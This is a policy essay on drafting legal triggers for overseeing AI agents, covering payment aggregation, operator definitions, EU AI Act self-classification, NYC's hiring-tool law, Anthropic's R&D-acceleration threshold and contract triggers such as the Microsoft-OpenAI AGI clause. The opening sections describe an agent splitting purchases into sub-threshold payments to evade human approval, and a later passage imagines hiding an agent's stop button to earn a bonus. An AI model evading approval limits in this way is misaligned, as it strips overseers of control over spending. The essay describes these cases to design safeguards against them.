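Rules based on purpose are harder to apply when an AI agent is involved. Suppose a purchasing agent finds that orders above a limit wait two days for approval, and starts splitting them because it has been instructed to prioritise speed. A structuring offence would not cover this, because nobody at the company decided to evade the limit, unless someone noticed the splitting and let it continue. An aggregation rule would apply from the first order. A drafter should therefore use aggregation to decide when the duty applies, and consider intent only when deciding punishment.

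### Five payments of $9,000

Suppose a law requires a person to approve any payment over $10,000 made by an AI agent. A company tells its agent to buy 45 laptops at $1,000 each. The agent splits the job among five sub-agents, which each order nine laptops from the same shop. Each payment is $9,000, which is below the threshold, so the company spends $45,000 without a person approving any of it.

Making each sub-agent check the task's running total before it pays is reliable only if they pay in turn. The first payment brings the total to $9,000, and the second would bring it to $18,000, so the second sub-agent stops for approval. But sub-agents often run at the same time, so all five might read a total of zero, find that $9,000 is within the limit and pay within the same second.

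The software therefore has to reserve the money before any payment, as a hotel does when it places a hold on a credit card. The first sub-agent reserves $9,000, which leaves $1,000. The next four cannot reserve enough for their payments and must wait for a person to approve them. The company can then lose at most $9,000 without approval.

The choice of what to add up is harder. If a company's agents pay 200 unrelated invoices a day averaging $400, a limit on the company's total would be used up after 25 invoices. The rule should count payments that belong together:

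> For each limit in this law, an operator must add up all actions that serve the same task or purchase within any 30-day period, whichever agents, accounts, companies or suppliers carry them out. Payments to the same or connected recipients for similar things count as one purchase unless the operator shows that they are unrelated. An agent may act only after the operator's system has reserved the amount against the limit.

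Using five shops or five subsidiaries would not help the company, because the laptops would still serve one task. The company could buy nine laptops every 31 days, but it would then wait about four months for the last ones.

### Model, software and tools from different suppliers

Suppose the company rents a model from one supplier, buys orchestration software from a second and connects a payment tool from a third. Each supplier can truthfully say it did not sell an agent. The definition of a "covered agent" drafted earlier covers the combination, but it does not specify who must supervise it.

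The history of special purpose entities suggests looking at power first, and using gains and losses to find whoever hides it:

> A person operates a covered agent if the person can, alone or with others, set or change the agent's goals, permissions or budget, whether directly or through a company, a contract or other software. A person that stands to receive most of the gain from the agent's activity, or is likely to bear most of the loss even without a legal duty to do so, counts as an operator unless that person proves that it has no such power. These rules apply regardless of who owns the agent's parts or where they run. If an agent has several operators, each is responsible for every duty until one of them performs it.

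The company that wants the laptops is an operator because it sets the budget. The model supplier, which charges by use and cannot see the purchase order, is not an operator. The orchestration supplier becomes an operator if it keeps the power to change its customers' permissions remotely. This seems right, because a mistake in changing those permissions could release every customer's payments at once.

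The draft does not base supervision duties on the power to stop the agent, because a cloud host, a bank or an electricity company can do that and should not have to supervise the agent for that reason alone.

A company might also have a foreign subsidiary run the agent while staff at home decide what it does. Greenberger describes the same arrangement in swaps, where a bank's American staff negotiated and executed trades that the bank then assigned to a foreign affiliate. Under the draft, the home company is still an operator because its staff set the goals. If it instead hires an independent foreign contractor to set the goals but keeps the profits, it has to prove that it cannot give the contractor instructions. To escape an operator's duties completely, it would have to give up both control and most of the gain and loss, which would in effect make the agent another party's business.

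The last sentence of the draft prevents a gap like the one in the German credit-scoring case, where the lender and the agency could each say the other was responsible. The operators can still divide the work by contract. However, a small operator may have to answer for a large partner's failure, so the law should let the small operator recover the cost from that partner.

### When a customer becomes the provider

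The EU AI Act deals with one kind of split in Article 25. It gives most of the duties for a high-risk system to the provider, usually the company that developed it. A customer or other third party becomes the provider if it

1. puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market,
2. substantially modifies such a system and it remains high-risk, or
3. changes the purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk.

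If a recruitment agency buys a general office assistant and sets it to rank job applicants, the agency becomes the provider under the third rule. It must then manage the system's risks, write its technical documentation and have it assessed before use. This fits the principle that duties should go to whoever has control, because the agency chose the new purpose.

However, the agency may know very little about how the assistant works, so Article 25 requires the original supplier to cooperate and hand over the necessary information. But the supplier is exempt from that duty if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. One sentence in the terms of sale can therefore leave the agency without the information it needs to perform its duties.

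The Act partly limits this tactic. A system's intended purpose depends partly on its advertising, so a supplier that promotes its assistant for ranking applicants is the provider of a high-risk system whatever its terms say. But a supplier can still keep the exemption by leaving the disclaimer in place and not advertising this use, even if it sees many job applications in its usage records. A better rule would end the exemption once the supplier knows of the use, and require it to either share the information or block the use.

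The second rule fits agents poorly because it assumes that someone modified the system, while an agent's behaviour can also drift as it gathers memories and responds to feedback. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose drift nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. If so, neither the supplier nor the customer can escape its duties by saying that the agent changed on its own. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties, so there is little evidence yet of how authorities will apply Article 25.

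### An anti-avoidance clause and the problem of notice

Aggregation and control tests still leave gaps, such as a laptop order every 31 days. An anti-avoidance clause can cover arrangements that nobody listed in advance:

> If a main purpose of an arrangement is to keep an activity outside this law or below one of its limits, this law applies as if the arrangement did not exist, even if the activity falls outside a definition. The regulator must show that the arrangement leaves the risk substantially unchanged. This clause does not apply if the operator shows that it would have made the same arrangement without this law. An operator may ask the regulator in advance whether this clause applies, and may rely on the answer. The regulator may fine an operator only for hiding the arrangement or for continuing it more than 30 days after a written warning.

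The words "even if the activity falls outside a definition" are included because of *Dimension*, where a general power to prevent evasion was not enough to uphold the Federal Reserve's wider definitions. The second sentence protects a company that avoids the law by making its agent safer, for example by removing its access to payments.

Opponents of such clauses object that a company cannot know what is forbidden until an official has judged its motives. The objection has force, because innocent and evasive arrangements can look identical. For example, security engineers recommend giving each sub-agent as few permissions as possible, which also produces many small agents that fall below every limit. Enforcement can then harm innocent people. The US tax authority used the law against structuring, which means splitting transactions to avoid bank reporting, to seize legally earned money from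 small businesses that had made deposits below $10,000. In 2019 Congress barred such seizures unless the money came from an illegal source or the person was hiding another crime.

Firms raised the same complaint about the CFTC's 2013 guidance, under which the agency judged guarantees by "all the facts and circumstances". The agency agreed in 2020, writing that a specific standard was preferable to an open-ended one.

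But a company that rearranges its business mainly to escape a rule already knows about the rule, so it can't credibly claim surprise. Companies with mixed or innocent reasons do deserve protection, and procedural safeguards can help them. Britain's general anti-abuse rule for tax, in force since 2013, applies only to arrangements that nobody could reasonably regard as reasonable. The tax authority must also obtain an independent panel's opinion before using the rule, and there was no special penalty for the first three years. The draft above is broader, so its advance rulings and its warning before most fines matter more. It would be too vague for criminal penalties, for which a legislature should require proof of intent to evade, as Congress does for structuring.

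Even a clear clause might not have stopped the banks from removing their guarantees. The regulator would have had to be willing to act and to show that the risk was substantially unchanged, which the banks disputed. In their comments on the draft guidance, Goldman Sachs and SIFMA had urged the CFTC to leave guarantees alone and rely on its power against evasion. After the banks removed the guarantees, SIFMA argued in a memo to them that this was not evasion. Greenberger thought it plainly was, but saw so little prospect of federal action that he called on the states to sue.

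## Deciding who judges whether the trigger is met

An anti-avoidance clause works only against arrangements that the regulator knows about. If a firm privately decides that its agent falls outside the law and keeps no record of why, the regulator may never learn that there is a decision to review. New York City's law on hiring software lets employers decide whether it applies to them, and nobody can tell how many are breaking it.

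### A hiring law that employers apply to themselves

New York City's Local Law 144 forbids employers to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion with an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

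The statute, City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), has a fairly broad definition. It covers any process derived from machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI that produces a "simplified output", such as a score or recommendation, and that an employer uses "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, then narrowed that last phrase by rule. A tool now meets it only if the employer

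1. relies solely on the output,
2. gives the output more weight than any other single criterion, or
3. uses the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgment.

Suppose an employer gives a software score 40% of the weight, an interview 30% and work experience 30%. The second test covers the tool, because nothing else counts for more. If the employer instead combines the interview and experience into a single "recruiter assessment" worth 60%, the tool no longer meets that test, even though every applicant's total stays the same.

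Outsiders cannot see these weights. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the vendor that created a tool is not responsible for auditing it. In the same document, the department asks people who complain to give the tool's name and type, which an applicant who never received a notice is unlikely to know.

### What 155 investigators could not find out

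For *Null Compliance* (2024), researchers trained 155 Cornell University students to look for audit reports and notices as a job seeker would. In October and November 2023, the students searched the websites of 391 employers and their profiles on two job sites, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask what the search had missed.

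Of the 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit report and 13 had posted a notice. Among the 267 that were advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted a report and 12 a notice. The students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices sent only to applicants. The sample also came largely from employers that hire Cornell graduates, which leaves out much of the city's labour market.

The low numbers look like mass disobedience, but the study lists seven possible reasons for an employer's silence. The employer might

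- use no such tool,
- use one without knowing about the law,
- have decided that its tool is out of scope,
- still be looking or waiting for an auditor,
- have an audit report that it has chosen to hide,
- have sent the notice by email or post, or
- have posted the documents where nobody could find them.

An employer that posts no audit may be acting lawfully or breaking the law, and outsiders can't tell which. The researchers call this "null compliance". If all 267 employers with New York jobs used tools that the law covers, about 5% of them posted the required audit. If only the 14 that posted one used such tools, the rate was 100%. The public record doesn't show where the true rate falls between those figures.

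Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said that the law did not apply to them, which suggests that many employers had treated themselves as outside its scope. One employer posted an audit report with a disclaimer that its tool was not really covered. Another said it had stopped using such tools for New York jobs to comply, so the law did change some behaviour.

Employers also had a financial reason not to post their audits. According to the study, the highest possible fine is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost much more. Plaintiffs can use an audit report as evidence in such a case. The report divides the rate at which a tool selects each group by the rate for the most-selected group, and American practice treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8. But auditors told researchers in a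 companion study that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that figure, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The published reports therefore probably make hiring software look fairer than it is.

The researchers mainly propose covering any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, whatever the employer says about how it uses the result. That would defeat the 60% "recruiter assessment". It would work less well for an AI agent that reads 400 applications and books 20 interviews, since a firm could argue that the agent produced no score or ranking. It would also leave private companies to decide whether the rule covers them. The study also suggests a common repository for audit reports, which would show who had complied but not why everyone else was missing.

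### The State Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review that called the city's enforcement of the law up to June 2025 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had examined 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

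This comparison shows that checking was weak, but it does not measure how many employers wrongly treat themselves as out of scope. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had already identified all 32 companies as having published bias audits. The possible violations concerned matters such as audit quality and auditor independence. Neither DCWP nor the Comptroller tested a sample of employers that had not published audits.

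DCWP was supposed to learn about those employers through complaints, but it received very few. When the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's helpline to report problems with hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. The helpline told one caller to complain to the employer. DCWP had also arranged to get expert help from the city's technology office, but Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) reports that DCWP did not consistently use it when deciding whether a tool was covered.

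DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That was true, but under this law widespread non-compliance would leave little evidence. DCWP accepted ten of the audit's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to research why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding unreported violations. *Null Compliance* had faulted the law for giving DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative, but Timko and Schmidt report the Comptroller's view that the law allows such investigations but DCWP rarely conducts them.

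Enforcement may become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner with more money, more staff, a new research division and an early interest in algorithmic decisions. The commissioner can issue subpoenas, which could force an employer to reveal its weights, but DCWP would still have to choose which to ask among thousands of employers that have disclosed nothing.

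### The EU's written self-exclusion

Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act also lets a company judge its own product, but requires it to write down its reasons. A system used in one of the Act's listed areas, such as hiring, normally counts as high-risk. The provider may decide that it does not if the system poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights because it only

1. performs a narrow procedural task,
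2. improves the result of work that a person has already finished,
3. detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it, or
4. prepares for an assessment that someone else will make.

Any one of these is enough, and the fourth could cover a lot. For example, a firm might argue that software that ranks applicants only prepares for the recruiter's decision. The Act blocks this argument by making an exception for systems that profile people, which are always high-risk. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate someone, for instance to predict how well they will do a job.

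Nannini and colleagues describe recruitment agents that screen and rank candidates, schedule interviews and draft rejections. A provider could not exclude such an agent by arguing that scheduling is procedural, because the agent also ranks candidates. It could plausibly exclude a separate program that only finds free slots in a calendar.

Under the Act as passed in 2024, the provider must document its assessment before putting the system on the market and give it to the authorities on request. It must also register the system in an EU database, stating which of the four conditions it relies on and summarising its grounds. An authority that has reason to doubt the classification can investigate, and can fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the high-risk duties.

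In its November 2025 Digital Omnibus proposal, the Commission sought to drop this registration duty and keep only the internal document. Legislators changed the Omnibus before adopting it, so the current registration rule is in the amended Act, not the proposal. Because the high-risk duties are postponed, it is too early to know how often providers will use Article 6(3) or how closely authorities will check them.

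Registration is a small burden, but it matters because it helps authorities find the firms to check. An authority can ask any provider for its internal document, but it first has to know that the provider has a system in one of the listed areas. A register lists the providers that have claimed the exception. Without one, Europe would have better documentation than New York but much the same difficulty finding firms. Even a register shows only what firms choose to enter. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) describes a similar weakness in the city's oversight of its own AI use, because the city relies on its agencies to report their tools.

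### Anthropic's doubling threshold

A judgment about scope is harder to check when it depends on an estimate, as it did when OpenAI interpreted its own autonomy condition for GPT-5.3-Codex. Anthropic's safety policy raises the same problem, because its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research is met when the AI's help doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve.

In August 2026, Anthropic said in a public risk report that AI had sped up its research significantly but had not yet doubled its pace. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version was less certain and gave a central estimate of just under two times. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two. The public statement matched the central estimate but left out how close it was to a doubling.

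The difference became known because METR, the nonprofit evaluator, read both versions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to Brinsa, METR also calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

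METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, shows that whoever chooses the method can determine whether the trigger is met. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's best guess was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Different ways of analysing the main benchmark index gave results from 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. If the threshold counts only that part, AI's contribution to an overall doubling is a factor of roughly 1.8, which is below the threshold.

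Five days later, Anthropic declared the threshold met in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing for its stock-market listing. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that the previous version of the filing had said only that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold. A day before the declaration, Anthropic had published a document saying that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met it. Zinner points out that both the document and the declaration can be true, since the document concerns a single model and the declaration concerns the direction of the company's research. A drafter should specify which of the two counts toward the trigger.

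METR's findings may have prompted the declaration, but the timing alone does not prove it. Another reason for caution in a stock-market filing is that false statements to investors can lead to expensive lawsuits. Admitting that the threshold was met also required little of Anthropic. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that, under version 3.0 of the policy, doing so committed the company to pursue the relevant goals on its own public list. The case is weak evidence that a firm would be as forthcoming if meeting the threshold required it to stop selling a product.

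It does suggest a rule for uncertain measurements:

> A firm that reports being below a threshold must publish its best estimate, the range it considers plausible and the method it used. If the range includes the threshold, the firm must treat the threshold as met.

Under this rule, Anthropic would have had to treat the threshold as met in August. The rule gives firms a reason to report ranges that are too narrow, so someone outside the firm must be able to examine the method.

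### What an outside evaluator can and cannot settle

METR had several advantages over a New York job seeker. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and held some fifteen interviews. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access and let it use their models for free.

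But Anthropic invited METR, and an evaluator that needs future invitations has a reason to be tactful. Anthropic could also require redactions, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to say that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. The public therefore knows that evidence is missing but can't check the conclusion against it.

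These terms were still better than earlier ones. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR. The reviewers saw only the company's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it did not and made no redactions. A law that relies on outside evaluators should bar companies from vetoing publication, let the regulator choose or approve the evaluator, and give the regulator the full text even when the public gets a shorter one.

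### Five ways to assign the decision

A law can let the firm decide whether the trigger is met, let it decide subject to conditions, or give the decision to someone else. No study has compared these options directly, so the assessments below are judgments based on the cases above.

| Who decides | Main cost | How a firm can game it | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm, privately (self-classification) | Almost none | Decide that the law does not apply and say nothing | Cheap duties whose scope outsiders can check |
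| The firm, in a filing with reasons | An hour or two per deployment, plus spot checks | File false or standard reasons and hope nobody checks | Most deployments |
| The regulator, which presumes coverage until the firm proves otherwise | Evidence from the firm and a decision on each claim | Choose favourable tests | Agents with permission to do serious harm |
| The regulator, by designation | Expert staff who can find and study products | Stay unnoticed or challenge the decision in court | A few large models or companies |
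| An outside evaluator | Months of expert work | Choose the evaluator, limit its access or redact its report | A few hard questions about capability |

METR's eleven weeks of work took about 27 person-weeks. Giving 1,000 deployments the same attention would take more than 500 people a full year. By contrast, 1,000 exclusion filings at two hours each would take one person a little over a year.

Who bears the burden of proof can matter as much as who makes the first decision, because that party loses when the evidence is missing. Suppose an agent has sent money to the wrong people, and its operator kept no record of the agent's permissions. If the regulator must prove that the law covered the agent, the operator benefits from the missing record. If the operator must prove that the law did not cover the agent, it has a good reason to keep records, since their absence would hurt its case. The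 operator should normally bear this burden because it can produce the evidence far more easily than anyone else.

A presumption of coverage is stricter than a filing requirement because the firm has to comply until it shows that the trigger isn't met. That is reasonable for an agent that can empty a bank account but excessive for one that manages a calendar. For most deployments, the firm's own view can stand until someone challenges it, if the firm has filed that view with its reasons.

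### A one-page exclusion filing

The filing should record facts that an inspector can check, and a legal conclusion alone is not enough. For example, a chain of dental clinics with an email assistant might file this:

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Operator and responsible person | The company's legal name; its operations manager, by name |
| Deployment | Assistant that drafts replies to patients' emails; suppliers of the model and software; in use from 1 March |
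| Access | Reads the inbox and the calendar and saves drafts; cannot send, book, delete or pay |
| Scale | About 900 emails a month |
| Reason for exclusion | Has no access that would let it take an action covered by the definition |
| Evidence | Dated export of the account's permissions, kept for five years |
| Strongest argument for coverage, and the reply | Staff might send drafts unread; in a trial month they changed 61% of them |
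| Changes that end the exclusion | Permission to send, book, delete or pay; any use other than drafting |
| Declaration | Signed statement that the facts are true |

The entry on the strongest argument for coverage is the most useful to an inspector because it shows where the clinics' case is weakest. A firm that leaves out an obvious problem will also find it hard to claim later that it made an honest mistake. (The tests described earlier cover whether the staff's changes amount to real review.) The regulator should publish everything except the evidence and any details that would help an attacker.

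The filing duty needs a trigger of its own, or firms will simply decide privately that they have nothing to file. Because filing is cheap, this trigger can be broad and crude:

> Before an organisation connects a machine-learning model to any tool, account or database, it must either perform this law's duties for covered agents or file an exclusion stating why they do not apply. An exclusion ends when a fact stated in it stops being true. Filing an exclusion does not mean it has been approved. In any dispute, the organisation must prove the facts in its exclusion or, if it has filed none, that its software is not a covered agent. An organisation with more than 250 employees that has no such software must say so once a year.

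A firm could avoid the first sentence by using a rule-based program, but it would gain little, because the definition of a covered agent drafted earlier applies to any kind of software. The firm would have to prove, without a filing to rely on, that it fell outside that definition. The last sentence covers the most common innocent reason for not filing. If New York had such a rule for hiring tools, every large employer in the study would need an audit report, an exclusion or a statement that it used no tool, and having none of these would itself be a violation.

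A regulator could check a random sample of filings instead of reading them all. If it received 30,000 and thoroughly checked 300, it could estimate the share of wrong exclusions to within a few percentage points. At one working day per check, one inspector could finish in less than a year and a half. The regulator should also check a random sample of the organisations that said they had no such software.

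### Paperwork and small firms

The main objection to filings is that they burden the wrong people. A large company's lawyers can quickly draft a polished exclusion, while a bakery that uses an assistant to answer emails has to work out what a "covered agent" is. Many filings will also describe harmless software, and a dishonest firm may lie on the form.

Most of the burden on small firms is avoidable. Small firms usually buy standard products, so the supplier can file one exclusion for a product with locked permissions. Customers who change nothing can then rely on that exclusion. The law could also exempt very small firms from filing for software that can only read information. It should not exempt them for software that can spend money or alter records, because a small firm using such software can do as much damage as a large one.

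A filing makes a lie easier to punish, though it won't stop an employer determined to lie. In New York, an employer can say nothing and later claim it thought its tool was out of scope. An employer that has signed a statement about what its software can access must defend a factual claim that an inspector can check against the account settings.

Firms may also fear that a candid filing will be used against them in a lawsuit, as New York employers fear with their bias audits. This could make them vague when they state the strongest argument for coverage, the entry where candour is most useful. The law could bar courts from treating that argument as an admission, while leaving firms fully liable for false statements of fact.

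Many firms will still copy their reasons from a template, which is acceptable if they all use the same standard product. But if the same paragraph appears in 400 filings for agents with different permissions, the regulator should check those filings first.

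## Writing the trigger into a contract

A firm that buys an AI agent can write its own definition of an agent into the contract, along with the duties it triggers. The definition can be more precise than a statute's because the parties know which accounts the agent will use and can set limits in euros. The contract can also require information that no regulator collects, such as a record of every payment.

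A contract mainly protects the people who sign it. Suppose a housing association buys an agent that reads tenants' repair requests, books tradespeople and pays them. If the agent overlooks a report of a gas leak, the tenant usually can't enforce the supplier's promises about supervision. The association and the supplier can also drop those promises without asking the tenants. English law lets a contract give outsiders enforceable rights, but standard terms often exclude those rights.

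The side with more bargaining power usually drafts the contract. A broad definition in an oversight statute brings more systems under supervision, but in a contract it helps whichever side gains when the definition is met. The side that gains may also be able to bring about the trigger itself, as happened with swaps on the debts of an American homebuilder.

### A default made to order

A credit default swap works like insurance against a company's failure to pay its debts. The buyer pays a regular fee, and the seller compensates the buyer if the company defaults. Traders price these swaps on the assumption that the company will try to avoid default.

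IFR's *CFTC steps into debate on voluntary defaults* describes how the homebuilder Hovnanian agreed to default on some of its debt in return for a low-cost loan from GSO, the credit arm of the investment firm Blackstone. The default would trigger payouts on $333 million of swaps that GSO had bought, according to BloombergQuint's *Canyon’s Friedman Laments GSO’s ‘Unseemly’ Hovnanian Swaps Deal* (2018). It would barely hurt Hovnanian, because the interest it would skip was due on bonds that the company had bought back and placed with an affiliate, as ABI's *Blackstone Unit Acknowledges Hovnanian Swaps Backlash* reports.

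The plan relied on a low threshold in the standard swap contract, under which missing $1 million in payments was enough for a default. Kramer Levin's *Unconventional CDS Credit Events* explains that a company could miss that amount and trigger the swaps without reaching the larger thresholds at which a default on one debt puts its other debts in default too.

A company that arranges its own default can also increase the payout, which depends on the cheapest bond that a swap buyer may hand over:

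payout ≈ amount insured × (1 − price of the cheapest bond ÷ its face value).

If that bond trades at 90% of its face value, swaps on $333 million of debt pay about $33 million. If the company first issues a bond on such poor terms that it trades at 50%, the same swaps pay about $167 million.

Solus, a hedge fund that had sold swaps on Hovnanian, sued, alleging fraud. A federal judge refused to block the deal in January 2018, according to GSO's lawyers at Friedman Kaplan (2018). In April the CFTC's staff warned that manufactured defaults could undermine the market, but Hovnanian skipped the payment a week later. The parties then settled. Clifford Chance's *Narrowly Tailored Credit Event Briefing* (2020) explains that the settlement released Hovnanian from its promise not to pay, so in the end there was no default for the purposes of the swaps. The case shows how weak the trigger was, but not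 whether GSO would have won at a full trial.

### Linking the trigger to real distress

ISDA, the dealers' trade association, then fixed its standard contract. The *2019 Narrowly Tailored Credit Event Supplement* lets the parties add a "Credit Deterioration Requirement". With this option, a missed payment counts as a default only if it results from, or results in, "a deterioration in the creditworthiness or financial condition" of the company.

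The requirement is about cause. A company in poor financial health could otherwise arrange a default and point to its real difficulties, so ISDA's guidance says that the company's condition at the time is not conclusive. The guidance lists signs that a default is artificial:

- An essential purpose of the arrangement is to benefit someone who holds a swap.
- The company agrees to issue a new bond that is likely to be the cheapest.
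- The company had enough cash to pay.
- It pays promptly once the grace period has ended.
- Only affiliates, or others unlikely to enforce the debt, hold the bonds.

Evidence that a default is real includes an earlier announcement of financial distress, the hiring of restructuring advisers and bonds held by several investors. An arranged default can still count if it is part of a genuine rescue of a company that would otherwise probably go bankrupt.

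This repair creates uncertainty. Shearman & Sterling's *ISDA Proposes Amendments to the 2014 ISDA Credit Derivatives Definitions* (2019) pointed out that the proposal would require a subjective judgment. ISDA accepts that the new wording may exclude some missed payments that nobody arranged. To reduce that risk, its guidance lets the committee that rules on defaults presume that a missed payment is real unless the available information suggests otherwise. The committee has no duty to investigate, so a well-hidden arrangement could still succeed.

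Contracts are also harder to fix than statutes. Congress could redefine "bank" for every institution at once, but ISDA's new swap wording applied to existing contracts only if the parties agreed. ISDA (2019) opened a protocol for agreeing to it in September 2019 and reopened it for under three weeks in January 2020. Parties that expected to profit from the old wording had a reason not to sign.

A contract for an AI agent can create the same weakness. Suppose the housing association promises the supplier a bonus once the agent has worked for 90 days "without human intervention". The supplier can earn it by making the agent more reliable or by making the stop button hard to find. Following ISDA's approach, the association should pay only if interventions stopped because the agent made fewer errors, and should measure errors in a sample that the supplier does not choose.

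### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

In OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, the party that stood to gain from the trigger also decided whether it was met. Microsoft first invested in 2019, and its rights to OpenAI's technology were to end when OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The contract, which became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). Nolan (2025) explains in *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains* that OpenAI alone could decide when it had built such a system.

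The definition is functional, but it leaves out how to count work. Suppose a system outperforms people at 90% of office work, and office work makes up 45% of the economy's output. If physical work counts, the system outperforms people at only about 40% of all work, which is not "most", but it passes easily if the test covers only work that software can do.

Accounts differ on why Microsoft accepted this wording. The Information reports that Microsoft's executives had few reservations because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy. Futurism, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that some executives thought the clause "arbitrary and unenforceable" but agreed because Microsoft was so far behind in AI. Both accounts are plausible, and in both Microsoft had little reason or power to negotiate the details.

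A later agreement, made in 2023, reportedly added a profit test. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a report that under this agreement OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the test as an addition to the original definition, not a replacement.

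The profit test would have been hard to apply, although profit looks easier to verify than intelligence. The test reportedly concerned the ability to earn $100 billion, so someone would have had to forecast the earnings of a company that was losing money. The high figure helped Microsoft by making AGI seem far away. The dispute continued, however, and OpenAI executives reportedly discussed declaring AGI based on a coding agent that was better than an advanced human programmer.

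In October 2025 the companies took the final decision away from OpenAI by agreeing that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft had the leverage to demand this because OpenAI needed its approval to restructure. GeekWire found in court filings that Microsoft had supplied 85% of the partners' contributions in 2019, which gave it an effective veto over major decisions.

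The same deal made less depend on whether AGI had been reached. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last through 2032, with or without AGI. Its exclusive rights, its share of OpenAI's revenue and its access to confidential research methods still depended on AGI, though that access would end in 2030 at the latest. The panel was an improvement, but the announcement left out who would appoint it, how long it could take and what would happen if its members disagreed.

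In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft stated jointly that the definition and the process were unchanged (OpenAI, 2026). Two months later the companies amended the agreement again. Microsoft announced that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", up to a total cap, and that its own licence would last through 2032 but no longer be exclusive. Willison infers that the AGI clause no longer applies. That is clearly right for the payments and very likely for the licence. The announcement does not mention the panel or the research methods, so AGI may still matter somewhere in the unpublished text.

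Fixed dates and a cap are a good way to divide money when nobody can measure the trigger, but they would be a poor basis for oversight because the parties cannot choose in advance the date when an agent becomes dangerous. The episode also shows how little protection outsiders get, since the two companies could bargain away a clause that withheld AGI from a commercial partner, even though that clause could have served the public.

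### Who gains from a broad definition

Most contracts that define AI agents today are standard terms, and the party that writes them usually defines agents broadly where that helps it.

Online marketplaces control access with broad terms. PYMNTS's *eBay Blocks Use of AI ‘Buy-For-Me’ Agents* quotes terms that forbid, without eBay's permission, robots, scrapers and "other automated means", including "buy-for-me agents, LLM-driven bots, or any end-to-end flow" that tries to place orders without human review. A shopping agent that asks its user to approve each order might fall outside the last phrase, but it would still be an automated means and so would still need eBay's permission.

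Morton (2026), in *eBay Explicitly Bans AI “Buy For Me” Agents*, reports that eBay told users its ban on these agents clarified an existing ban on scraping. The agent ban took effect on 20 February 2026 and benefits eBay and the companies it chooses as partners. EMARKETER's *Ebay joins Amazon in tightening control over AI shopping agents* presumes that the ban applies to tools from Amazon and the AI search company Perplexity but not to ChatGPT, because eBay has worked with OpenAI on a shopping trial. Senator Warner's draft bill would take much of this discretion away from the largest platforms.

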